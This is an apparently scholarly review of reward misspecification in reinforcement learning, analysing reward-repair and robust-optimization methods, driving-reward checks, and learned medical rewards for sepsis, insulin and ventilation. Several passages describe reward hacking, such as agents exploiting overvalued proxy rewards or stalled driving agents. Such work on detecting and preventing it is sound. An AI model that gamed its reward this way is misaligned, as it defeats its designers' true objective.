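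In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and collects episodes from that agent and from a reference policy. A person then compares many pairs of episodes and says which one in each pair is better. A neural network learns the correction from these answers, and the next round begins with the corrected reward.

The network minimizes a loss that favors three things:

- The corrected reward should agree with the person's preferences. The standard model assumes that a person prefers one episode to another with a probability that rises with the difference in total reward, so that a difference of 2 gives 88%.
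- Where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, the correction should stay near zero for both episodes.
- Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the correction should stay near zero for the better episode.

Suppose the original reward gives 10 to a course of treatment that provides far too little insulin and 6 to an adequate one. Raising the 6 to 11 or lowering the 10 to 5 would both fix the ranking. The loss favors lowering the 10, because raising the 6 would teach the agent that whatever the reference policy did is excellent, and the agent might copy it instead of looking for something better. The two restraints on the correction weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the network can still raise rewards if the evidence supports it.

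The insulin test started from the cost reward, with health risk as the true objective. This should have been a hard case, because the loss suits rewards that overvalue bad behavior, while the cost reward also undervalues good but expensive treatment. The reference policy imitated a few demonstrations by a standard feedback controller. After two rounds, the repaired reward already produced much healthier patients than any competing method, including a penalty on unfamiliar states. It later beat the reference policy and nearly matched training on the true objective. Removing the restraint on the better episode hurt performance more in this test than removing the other restraint.

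### Who would make the comparisons?

A program, not doctors, generated the preferences from the true objective. It chose the healthier episode with a probability that depended on the difference in total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting this many expert judgments would have cost too much.

Each round of the insulin test compared each of 39 episodes from the agent with each of 39 from the reference policy, for a total of 1,521 comparisons. Two rounds require 3,042, which would take a doctor about 50 hours at a minute each. A doctor could save much of that time by ranking the 78 episodes in each round or grading them one by one, though the study did not test this.

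The simulated judge also differed from a doctor in a way that probably made the task easier. Health risk differs widely between episodes. With the program's discount factor of 0.99, a difference of 1 in average risk changes the total by up to 100 points, and a wrong answer is then practically impossible under the model. Unless the code rescales these totals, the judge almost never made a mistake about insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier preferences only in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Results there held up with slightly more noise but got worse when they doubled the parameter that controls it.

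To save memory, the program cut each 20-day episode into three parts of nearly a week and compared those. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, the first day carries 94% of the weight in each part. The simulated judge therefore ignored most of what happened later in the week, including any dangerously low blood sugar on the fourth night. A doctor would look at the whole week and might well disagree with the simulated judge.

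A more serious weakness is that the repaired reward can fail under longer training. New agents did well, even from different random starting points, when they trained for about as long as the agents in the repair process. With much longer training, the traffic and pandemic agents held steady or improved, but the insulin agents eventually got worse. This is probably because the correction covers only the kinds of bad treatment that agents had found during the repair, and further training uncovers others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means the reward is safe only for an agent that doesn't optimize it too well. Longer training produced the same pattern in Riverraid.

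The paper also proves that once further rounds stop changing the agent, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences and comparisons that cover everything either policy might do. Even then, the policy may not be the best one. In one of the paper's examples, the method stops at a policy that beats the reference but misses a better option because the comparisons never reveal it.

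### Training for the worst plausible objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the faulty reward but drop the assumption that it points in roughly the right direction everywhere. They consider every possible true objective that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst of them. This sounds like an endless search, but the worst case has an exact formula. In the same units as before, the smallest possible true gain is

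r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

With r = 0.6, P = 2 and D = 5, the new bound is 1.2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, which is a little tighter than the earlier bound of 0.35 for the same agent. With D = 13, the new bound is 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2.

The insulin test again used cost as the proxy and health risk as the true objective. It compared the new method with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, both in its original form and with much more training for the network that estimates D.

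| Policy | True return (thousands) | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −79.7 | 0 (from the formula) |
| Earlier penalty | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| Earlier penalty, better estimate of D | −48.3 | −8.8 |
| Worst-case training | −48.2 | −1.7 |

Measured by the patient's actual health, worst-case training did no better than the earlier penalty with a better estimate of D, and only slightly better than the penalty's original version. The reference policy came from Laidlaw and colleagues, who scored it at −72.6 in their own experiments. That score differs from the one in this comparison by far more than the methods differ from each other, though both should be for the same policy.

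The worst-case scores differ, but they are easy to misread. The method scores best, as expected, because it was trained to maximize this quantity. The reference policy scores exactly 0, since its P and D are both zero. Every trained agent in the table scores lower, so by this measure each is worse than keeping the reference policy unchanged, and the formula doesn't guarantee that any of them will improve health. The agents did improve it, by about 40%, but only because health risk was not the worst objective compatible with the assumed correlation.

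The results also depend heavily on r, which the designer has to choose.

| Assumed correlation r | True return, worst-case training (thousands) | True return, earlier penalty (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −169.3 | −90.2 |
| 0.3 | −118.3 | −79.1 |
| 0.5 | −125.1 | −94.4 |
| 0.6 | −95.9 | −68.0 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 | −71.6 |
| 0.8 | −33.3 | −53.5 |
| 0.9 | −48.2 | −50.9 |

At r = 0.6 and below, worst-case training left patients in worse health than either the reference policy or the earlier penalty did. This is odd because at a low r the formula gives the proxy little weight and heavily penalizes any departure from the reference policy, so the agent, which started from that policy, should have stayed close to it. At r = 0.1 its worst-case score was −318, far below the 0 it could have scored by not changing at all. The training evidently failed to find good solutions to its own optimization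 problem, and poor estimates of D are a plausible cause. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network that estimates D misses rare situations in the insulin simulator.

Liu and colleagues chose r = 0.9 because it had the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without the true objective. But a higher r assumes a more trustworthy proxy, so it usually improves the worst-case score of any agent that earns more proxy reward than the reference policy, whether or not the patient is healthier. Health was best at r = 0.8. They suggest estimating r from a sample of situations where the true reward is known. For a medical agent, clinicians would have to score a sample of recorded decisions, and their scores would have to capture what matters to the patient.

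## Self-driving rewards that fail simple checks

Designers of self-driving cars also have to weigh everyday progress against a small risk of killing someone, and their reward functions are often simple enough to check by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, 2023) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so they asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

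They propose eight checks. Failing any of the first five means that the reward is faulty, while the last three are warnings.

| Problem | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for how the agent behaves instead of what it achieves, with no good argument that this is safe |
| Wrong preferences | A trip that everyone considers worse scores higher |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than not driving even at an unacceptable crash rate |
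| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something bad that the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until an agent performed well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor |

IntelliLung's ventilation reward, in which three of the seven targets measure oxygen, would trigger the double-counting warning.

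### A crash, an arrival and a parked car

The second and third checks compare three trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway. In the second, it arrives safely, and in the third, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues added up the undiscounted reward for each trip under nine of the ten reward functions. (The tenth came from a task in which collisions were impossible.)

Under seven of the nine reward functions, the crash scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, where crashes injure no one, but the other six were for ordinary driving. The reward published with CARLA, a popular driving simulator, gives 1 point for each meter of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometer trip, the crash earns 501 points, arriving safely earns 1,003 and staying parked earns 0.

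The other two reward functions put the trips in the right order, so the next step is to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. One of them, from a 2018 study of intersections by David Isele and colleagues, deducts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, gives 1 for getting across and deducts 10 for a collision. A safe crossing takes about 4 seconds and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit earns −1. If p is the chance of a safe crossing, the two choices are equal when

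p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than waiting unless the car crashes on more than 16.5% of crossings, or about one in six. At roughly 20 meters per crossing, that is one crash every 0.11 km.

The strictest of the nine rewards, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues calculate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which implies that those drivers crash about once every 2,000 km. They estimated that rate by multiplying the usual rate for the age group by 37, which implies a usual rate of about one crash every 75,000 km.

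The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rewards, because the human figures cover all kinds of driving and count only crashes reported to the police, while the simulated tasks are short and difficult. But even if a car met just one of Isele's intersections per kilometer, waiting would not score higher than driving unless the car crashed more often than about once every 6 km.

A bigger weakness of the test is that its result depends on the penalty assumed for staying parked. LeTS-Drive deducts points for time and gives none for arriving. Knox and colleagues assumed that the parked car would wait for 120 seconds and score −120, compared with −31 for a safe trip. If the operator could cancel the trip without penalty, the parked car would score 0 and beat even a perfect driver. Knox and colleagues expected that different assumptions would not change the overall picture, but this one changes the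 test's conclusion from a reward that tolerates frequent crashes to one that favors never driving. A medical version of the test would also need a carefully chosen penalty for inaction, since withholding treatment can harm patients.

### The same test for a medical reward

Consider an invented reward for a sepsis agent. It gives +10 for survival, −10 for death and 0.5 for each four-hour step with normal blood pressure. Under a mild treatment, the patient is certain to survive, but blood pressure stays slightly low for two days, or 12 steps. The total is 10. An aggressive treatment keeps blood pressure normal but may kill the patient halfway through. Ignoring discounting, it earns 10 + 12 × 0.5 = 16 if the patient survives and −10 + 6 × 0.5 = −7 if the patient dies. If q is the chance of death, the treatments score the same when

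(1 − q) × 16 + q × (−7) = 10

which gives q = 6 / 23 = 0.26. The agent should therefore choose the aggressive treatment unless it kills more than about one patient in four, and all the patient gains is two days of better blood pressure.

To lower the break-even risk to 1 in 1,000, the designer would have to widen the gap between the rewards for survival and death from 20 points to about 6,000, or cut the bonus from 0.5 to about 0.0017 per step. A bonus that small would hardly help the agent learn. Potential-based shaping would avoid this trade-off because it would change all three totals equally, so better blood pressure alone couldn't justify any risk of death.

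Some benefits justify a risk. A patient in severe pain, for example, might accept a slightly more dangerous drug. The test shows how much danger the relief would justify under the reward. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money to make such trade-offs consistent. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a car trip worth $20 to the passenger would justify a risk of death of at most about 1 in 580,000.

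### Rewards for how to drive

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying in the middle of the lane or overtaking, or by penalizing it for changing lanes. They argue that designers should reward outcomes and let the agent learn how to achieve them. Staying in the middle of the lane has no value of its own, so an agent that gives up some safety for it gains nothing in return, whereas accepting a slightly slower trip to lower fuel costs can be an improvement overall. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

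Of the papers the team studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping from the true objective or guaranteed that it was safe. All seven papers whose rewards scored a crash above staying parked were among these eight, while the two rewards that passed that check had no shaping. This doesn't prove that shaping caused the failures. In CARLA's reward, for example, the points for distance outweigh the penalty for crashing, and progress toward the destination is a legitimate goal.

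The usual defense of small crash penalties is that large ones teach an untrained agent never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward whose large safety penalties made the car drive too cautiously. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues propose starting with an agent that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. The defense of small penalties is weaker for a medical agent trained on records, because the agent doesn't have to try bad treatments to learn.

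### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Eight of the driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the agent performed well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied what happens when people work this way. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour each with a simple game.

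The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it gets thirsty at random and can't eat while thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants chose these numbers as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being thirsty. The best policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever, much like the agent that never discharges a stable patient. 83% of participants chose their reward values by ranking how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.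 Designers who base medical rewards on severity scores can easily make the same mistake, because those scores also rank conditions.

Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward works well with one algorithm but does worse than another reward across algorithms in general. They tested all the rewards tried by 22 participants with three standard algorithms. These participants had each tried several rewards, and their final choice worked at least in the easier layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. Scores count the steps without hunger over 5,000 games, with a maximum of 1 million. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 for one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

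The 68% figure probably overstates overfitting. Booth and colleagues did not test the rewards with the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some participants may have picked a worse reward rather than one that suited their algorithm. Comparing several rewards under three algorithms also makes a clear difference more likely to arise by chance.

In a larger experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 107 of the participants' rewards with four algorithms. One reward scored 232,055 with a version of the deep Q-network and 107 with an algorithm called A2C. They picked this example because it was extreme, but the gap was still large in 30 new runs, with averages of about 139,000 for the deep Q-network and 15,000 for A2C. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation between their rankings of the rewards was between −0.08 and 0.13, so how well a reward worked with one algorithm was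 almost no help in predicting how well it worked with the other. Changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.07 across 5,196 rewards.

These results come from one small game, but designers of medical rewards work in much the same way. Festor's team tuned its hazard penalty on one agent, and the language model SepsisAgent was trained with reward constants that Raghu's team had chosen for a different kind of agent. Constants tuned for one algorithm may not work as well for another.

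### When partial credit stops progress

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, help explain why the same reward can work for one agent and fail for another. They studied *policy gradient* methods, which are the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods raise the probability of answers that score above the model's current average. In the simplest case, the push toward an answer is

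(probability of the answer) × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.818. Training pushes the model toward an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push toward the mediocre answer is 0.1 × 1.618 = 0.162, about 89 times the push of 0.0018 toward the best one. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so it rarely tries the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, even though the reward ranks every answer correctly. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 can speed up learning.

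Errors in a proxy reward can be harmful, harmless or beneficial. One kind of harmful error gives a bad answer more reward than the best answer, which leads to reward hacking. Another gives a bad but likely answer a middling reward, which can stall learning. Errors about very unlikely answers are mostly harmless, but the proof covers only a limited amount of training, and an agent that trains for longer may still find those answers.

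Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work to support repairing rewards that are too high, which they say are exactly the harmful errors it identifies. That claim is too strong, because an overly high reward does little harm if the model hardly ever gives the answer being rewarded, and a reward that is too low for the best answer can also be harmful.

Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. Sometimes partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so starting difficulty alone isn't enough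 to choose between them. These results don't apply directly to most of the hospital agents described so far, because those agents estimate the value of each treatment from records instead of sampling their own answers.

### Later driving rewards

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in driving. An older reward called Roach gives points for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator are red most of the time, so some agents learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

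Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with the percentage of the route that the car completes. Speeding and other minor violations reduce the reward, and a collision ends the trip. With the usual amount of data per training update, the new reward scored 21 and Roach scored 34 on a scale that combines distance and safety. With four times as much data per update, the new reward scored 38 and Roach scored 2. Comparing them at only one setting would have been misleading, as Booth and colleagues would predict. The new reward reached 64 after training on 300 million steps.

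The reward would still fail the check for wrong preferences. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points minus a penalty of 1, while a parked car earns 0, so a car that crashes on every trip scores higher than one that never leaves. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that beginners would not learn to stay parked. The best possible driver still avoids crashes, because a crash forfeits the rest of the route. The best driver therefore gets the highest score, but the score can't be used to judge whether an imperfect driver is safe enough to use.

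Other recent rewards have the same weakness. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 10 points for arriving and deducts 5 for a collision. If a parked car scores 0, then on these two terms alone, driving scores the same as staying parked when the car crashes on two trips out of three. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so the break-even crash rates are 71% for vehicles and 62.5% for pedestrians or cyclists. Both rewards also give points for speed and progress, which would raise these rates. A separate limit on collisions, outside the reward, could still make such an agent safe.

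Two other studies address the problem more directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which cites both Knox and Booth, measures how closely a reward's ranking of behavior matches a person's. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) stops every part of the reward from rising once the car is too close to an obstacle, so the car can't offset danger by making progress. Designers can use a program to check that the reward follows this rule before training begins.

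## Rewards written by language models or learned from clinicians

Most of the designers described so far chose their constants by hand, and many kept adjusting them until the agent behaved well. Other researchers have tried to get the reward from doctors' recorded decisions, their notes about patients, or a language model with some medical knowledge.

### Inferring a reward from doctors' decisions

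*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with recorded behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. For example, if doctors take patients off the ventilator at the first opportunity, they presumably give a large penalty to each extra day on it.

Many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any set of records. In the earlier example of the stable patient, discharging at once was best for any bonus below 1 per step, so we can't tell from records of prompt discharges whether the doctors' bonus is 0.9, 0 or −5. Potential-based shaping adds more candidates, because it changes the reward without changing the best policy.

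*Bayesian* inverse reinforcement learning ranks the candidates by assuming that doctors usually, but not always, make the best choice:

probability of choosing a in state s = e^(αQ(s, a)) / (sum of e^(αQ(s, b)) over all actions b)

Here α measures how consistent doctors are. If two treatments are worth 2 and 1, doctors choose the better one 73% of the time when α is 1 and 95% of the time when α is 3. The algorithm favors rewards that make the recorded decisions probable. Even with more data, it can't distinguish two rewards that differ only by a potential, because the potential cancels in the fraction.

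### Seven weights for weaning

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied the Bayesian method to Prasad and colleagues' weaning reward, which has seven constants. The data covered 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol. Every ten minutes, the agent chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of propofol to give. The Bayesian method converged, but a simpler method that compares average features of the agent's treatment with those of the doctors' did not.

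| Constant | What it applies to | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Vital signs in the normal range | 0.26 |
| C₂ | Sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| C₃ | Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C₄ | Each further step off it | 0.12 |
| C₅ | Criteria for removing the tube that the patient fails | 0.08 |
| C₆ | Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C₇ | Going back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator. But a policy trained with the inferred weights matched 53.9% of the doctors' decisions, and one trained with all seven weights equal matched 53.5%. Policies trained with three sets of random weights matched only 14% to 24%. The records therefore rule out some rewards but barely distinguish the inferred weights from equal ones, even though the weight C₆ is twice as large in the inferred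 set and C₇ is a seventh as large.

Part of the ambiguity arises because different constants can give exactly the same best policy. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.2 to C₃, 0.198 to C₇ and 0.002 to C₆ in the printed formula is the same as shaping with a potential of −0.2 on the ventilator and 0 off it. The extra reward for removing the tube is offset by a correspondingly larger penalty for putting it back.

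The sign of C₆ is also unclear. The paper describes it as a cost, but the printed formula adds it to the reward. If the program also added it, the largest inferred weight is a bonus for staying on the ventilator, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Such a bonus could fit the records well, because a patient on a ventilator is nearly always still on it ten minutes later.

For the same reason, the policy's 99.7% agreement with doctors on ventilation is less impressive than it looks. The average test record has about 1,065 steps. If a patient goes on the ventilator once and comes off once, a policy that always keeps the patient's current ventilation status disagrees with the doctors only at those two steps, so it agrees about 99.8% of the time. Agreement on sedation was only 54%.

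### Adding factors that predict death

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined guideline indicators with factors inferred from patient records. They acknowledged that the indicators doctors use to diagnose sepsis might be far from the best guide to treatment. Using the records of 14,012 patients, a decision-tree method ranked arterial oxygen pressure and prothrombin time (the time blood takes to clot) as the two most important measurements for mortality. The reward was a weighted sum of changes in these measurements and in the guideline indicators, and inverse reinforcement learning set the weights.

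| Reward based on changes in | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA (a short bedside version) | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen pressure and prothrombin time | 14.7% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen pressure and prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' treatment | 14.5% |

Policies trained on either reward alone did no better than clinicians, but combining the two rewards apparently cut deaths by a fifth. This is possible, but the mortality figures are very indirect. Yu and Huang estimated each policy's value, then inferred its mortality from a curve that relates value to death rates under the clinicians' treatment. A new policy can have a higher estimated value without reducing deaths as the curve predicts.

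A good predictor of death may also be a poor target for treatment. Fluids and vasopressors affect blood oxygen only indirectly, and the formula rewards a further rise even if the patient already has plenty. The learned policies gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians. As with earlier sepsis agents, the lower doses could come from confounding, so they aren't good evidence that the new factors helped.

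### When doctors are consistently wrong

The Bayesian method allows for occasional mistakes, but it treats a consistent mistake as a preference. In the data behind the revised AI Clinician, for example, doctors often left dangerously low blood pressure untreated. An algorithm could infer that they saw little harm in low pressure, even if they had other reasons or were wrong.

Yu and colleagues called a test case "expert" if the patient needed the breathing tube only once and passed the test of breathing without help. They attributed the other cases to wrong decisions, although some of those patients may just have been harder to wean. The inferred policy matched 44.5% of the doctors' sedation doses in the expert cases and 63.4% for patients who needed the tube more than once, so it resembled the doctors most closely in cases that Yu and colleagues considered failures. Equal weights produced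 almost the same pattern.

*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, presents inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy for badly specified rewards, but also reports growing calls to design rewards with clinicians from the start. Clinicians can point out when a common practice is a mistake, which an algorithm can't learn just from how often the practice occurs.

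### Learning from discharge summaries

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, that inverse reinforcement learning assumes doctors make nearly optimal decisions. Their method uses hospital discharge summaries to compare how well whole courses of illness went.

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays for sepsis from MIMIC-IV and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5. A 1 means a sudden death that better care might have prevented, and a 2 means death after a long or irreversible decline. Survivors get a 3 if they have severe lasting problems, a 4 for partial recovery and a 5 for good recovery. The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment.

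A neural network then learned a reward for each combination of state and dose, so that better courses would receive higher totals. For two courses i and j, where i has the higher score, the network minimizes

w × log(1 + e^(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards and m is the margin by which the better course should win. The margin grows with the gap in scores. The weight w is the gap multiplied by both relevance ratings, so a pair with scores of 5 and 3 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.4 has a weight of only 0.36.

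Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The language model matched a clinician's score 72% of the time, and two clinicians matched each other 74% of the time. On an agreement measure that penalizes large differences more, the figures were 0.910 and 0.917. This agreement is good, but some of it was easy to achieve because deaths always score 1 or 2 and the summaries record who died. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 49% between model and clinician and 52% between clinicians.

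As a control, Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and trained the reward again. Its correlations with patients' outcomes weakened to between −0.06 and 0.12. The reward trained on the real scores had correlations of 0.48 with days free of organ support and −0.57 with death. A reward for survival alone had a correlation of −0.64 with death, which is about as strong as this rank correlation can get when only 15% of patients die and most reward totals differ.

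The last processing step may have undone some of the learned preferences. Tan and colleagues divided each reward by a constant and applied the tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of individual rewards but can change the order of their totals. For example, if the constant is 1, a course of treatment with rewards of 3 and 0 has a total of 3 before tanh, and one with rewards of 1 and 1 has a total of 2. After tanh, the totals are 1.00 and 1.52, so the agent learns to prefer the second course.

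### Did the learned reward produce better treatment?

Tan and colleagues trained the same algorithm on four rewards and judged the resulting policies by the same patient outcomes, which Luo and colleagues had not done in their comparison of sepsis rewards. Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's actual doses were from a policy's recommendations, then estimated how outcomes changed with that distance, after adjusting for age, severity of illness and several other factors. The table gives the change in outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

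| Policy | Days free of organ support in the first week | Hours until shock resolved | Log odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | +0.48 |
| SOFA and lactate reward | −0.64 | +5.4 | +0.50 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | +0.50 |
| NEWS2 reward | −0.49 | +6.5 | +0.31 |
| Random treatment | +0.21 | −4.2 | −0.01 |

Patients whose doses were far from those the learned policy recommended spent more time on organ support and in shock. The pattern was similar, though mostly weaker, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

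The last row is a reason for caution. A random policy contains no medical knowledge, yet patients treated differently from it came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner. This is probably because patients who receive no drugs are farther from a random dose, on average, than patients on medium doses (2 levels versus 1.2 on the five-level scale for each drug). Distance therefore partly measures how much treatment a patient got, and so how ill the patient was, even after the adjustments.

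Two of the outcomes are also defined partly by treatment. A day free of organ support is a day without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis, and shock counts as resolved only after vasopressors stop. A policy that recommends few vasopressors will therefore automatically resemble the treatment of many patients who do well on these measures. For death, which isn't defined by treatment, the learned reward did no better than a reward based on survival alone. It was more strongly linked to where patients went after the hospital, but the language model had been instructed to treat going home as a sign of good recovery.

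Another problem is that the summary covers the whole hospital stay, while each record covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis. A complication in the third week can therefore lower the reward for doses given in the first three days.

### A reward function written by a language model

In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the reward function itself, as computer code. They specified the overall form:

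R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × (sum over measurements of weight × S × U)

S is the *survival* score, which rates from 0 to 1 how close a measurement is to its healthy range. U is *confidence* in the data and falls as the measurement gets older. C is a treatment penalty that rises with the dose and is meant to encourage restraint (the paper calls this *competence*). δ(t) shrinks the potential over time, and λ sets the weight of the treatment penalty.

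The language model first uses summary statistics to select up to seven important measurements, and clinicians check its choices. It then writes 20 candidate reward functions, filling in the healthy ranges, weights and rates of decay. The paper's sample reward for sepsis uses a confidence of e^(−hours/6), so a measurement keeps 14% of its weight 12 hours after it was taken. The agent can't order tests, and staff often test stable patients less, so under this formula the potential can fall because a patient is doing well.

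Xu and colleagues choose among the candidates by three correlations, calculated from the recorded stays:

- The survival score compares a stay's total reward with whether the patient lived and how steady the SOFA score was.
- The confidence score is higher if the reward gives lower totals to stays with older measurements.
- The competence score compares the total with the improvement in the patient's condition minus a charge for the doses.

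The method keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three criteria, then picks the one closest to the ideal. As printed, the formula for the survival score gives credit for each hour in which SOFA is less than 2 points above or below its starting value. A patient whose SOFA improves from 10 to 4 therefore loses that credit, just as a patient who deteriorated would.

The language model was instructed to write complete code, but all three sample rewards in the paper use undefined functions or variables. Someone presumably completed them before training.

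### How medR scored

Xu and colleagues tested medR on sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilation (2,168) and continuous dialysis for kidney failure (857). Weighted importance sampling gave these values, where higher is better:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Kidney therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' treatment) | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Survival only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
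| Physiology only, written by researchers | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Credit assigned by a language model | −17.86 | −20.72 | −38.98 |
| Code written by GPT-5 in one attempt | −28.68 | −21.97 | −39.90 |
| medR with GPT-OSS-20B | −12.44 | −18.42 | −39.49 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

The paper describes the GPT-4 results as improvements of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% over clinicians. The kidney result provides little evidence about medR, because a reward based on survival alone gave an improvement of 60.1% and the 95% intervals are very wide (−52.70 to −16.53 for medR, −51.31 to −17.35 for survival alone). In sepsis, medR clearly beat survival alone, but its interval overlaps that of a simple reward based on SOFA. The best evidence for medR comes from ventilation, where it beat both the survival reward and the researchers' physiological reward.

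None of these values measures patient outcomes. Xu and colleagues scored all the policies on one scale, using a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. This is fairer than scoring each policy by its own reward, but it favors agents trained on similar ideas of good treatment. An agent trained only on survival could save more patients and still score badly. The language model that wrote the candidate rewards was given each measurement's correlation with mortality, both when it selected measurements and when it wrote the rewards. Mortality was also a factor in choosing among the candidates. Xu and colleagues also plotted death rates against total reward, but only for the clinicians' treatment, so the plots don't show how many patients would survive under the trained policies.

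The clinicians' very low scores are another reason for caution. If the scoring reward has medR's form, with potentials between 0 and 1, the patient's condition can't lower the total by more than 1. Nearly all of the −54.50 would then be the penalty for treatment, and the ranking would mostly reflect which policies prescribe less. Xu and colleagues also treat agreement with doctors as a sign of quality, and medR's sepsis agent agreed slightly more often than the survival agent (27.7% and 25.4% of decisions for surviving patients). But this assumes that doctors are mostly right, and the scoring reward ranks them last in all three tasks.

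### Does medR discourage delay?

Potential-based shaping normally adds hints to a reward for the true objective. In medR, the potentials and the treatment cost are the whole reward. If a record ends after T steps, the potentials in between cancel and the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ × (discounted cost of treatment)

Setting the final potential to zero, as the shaping theorem requires, would leave only the penalty for treatment, so the best policy would be never to treat anyone.

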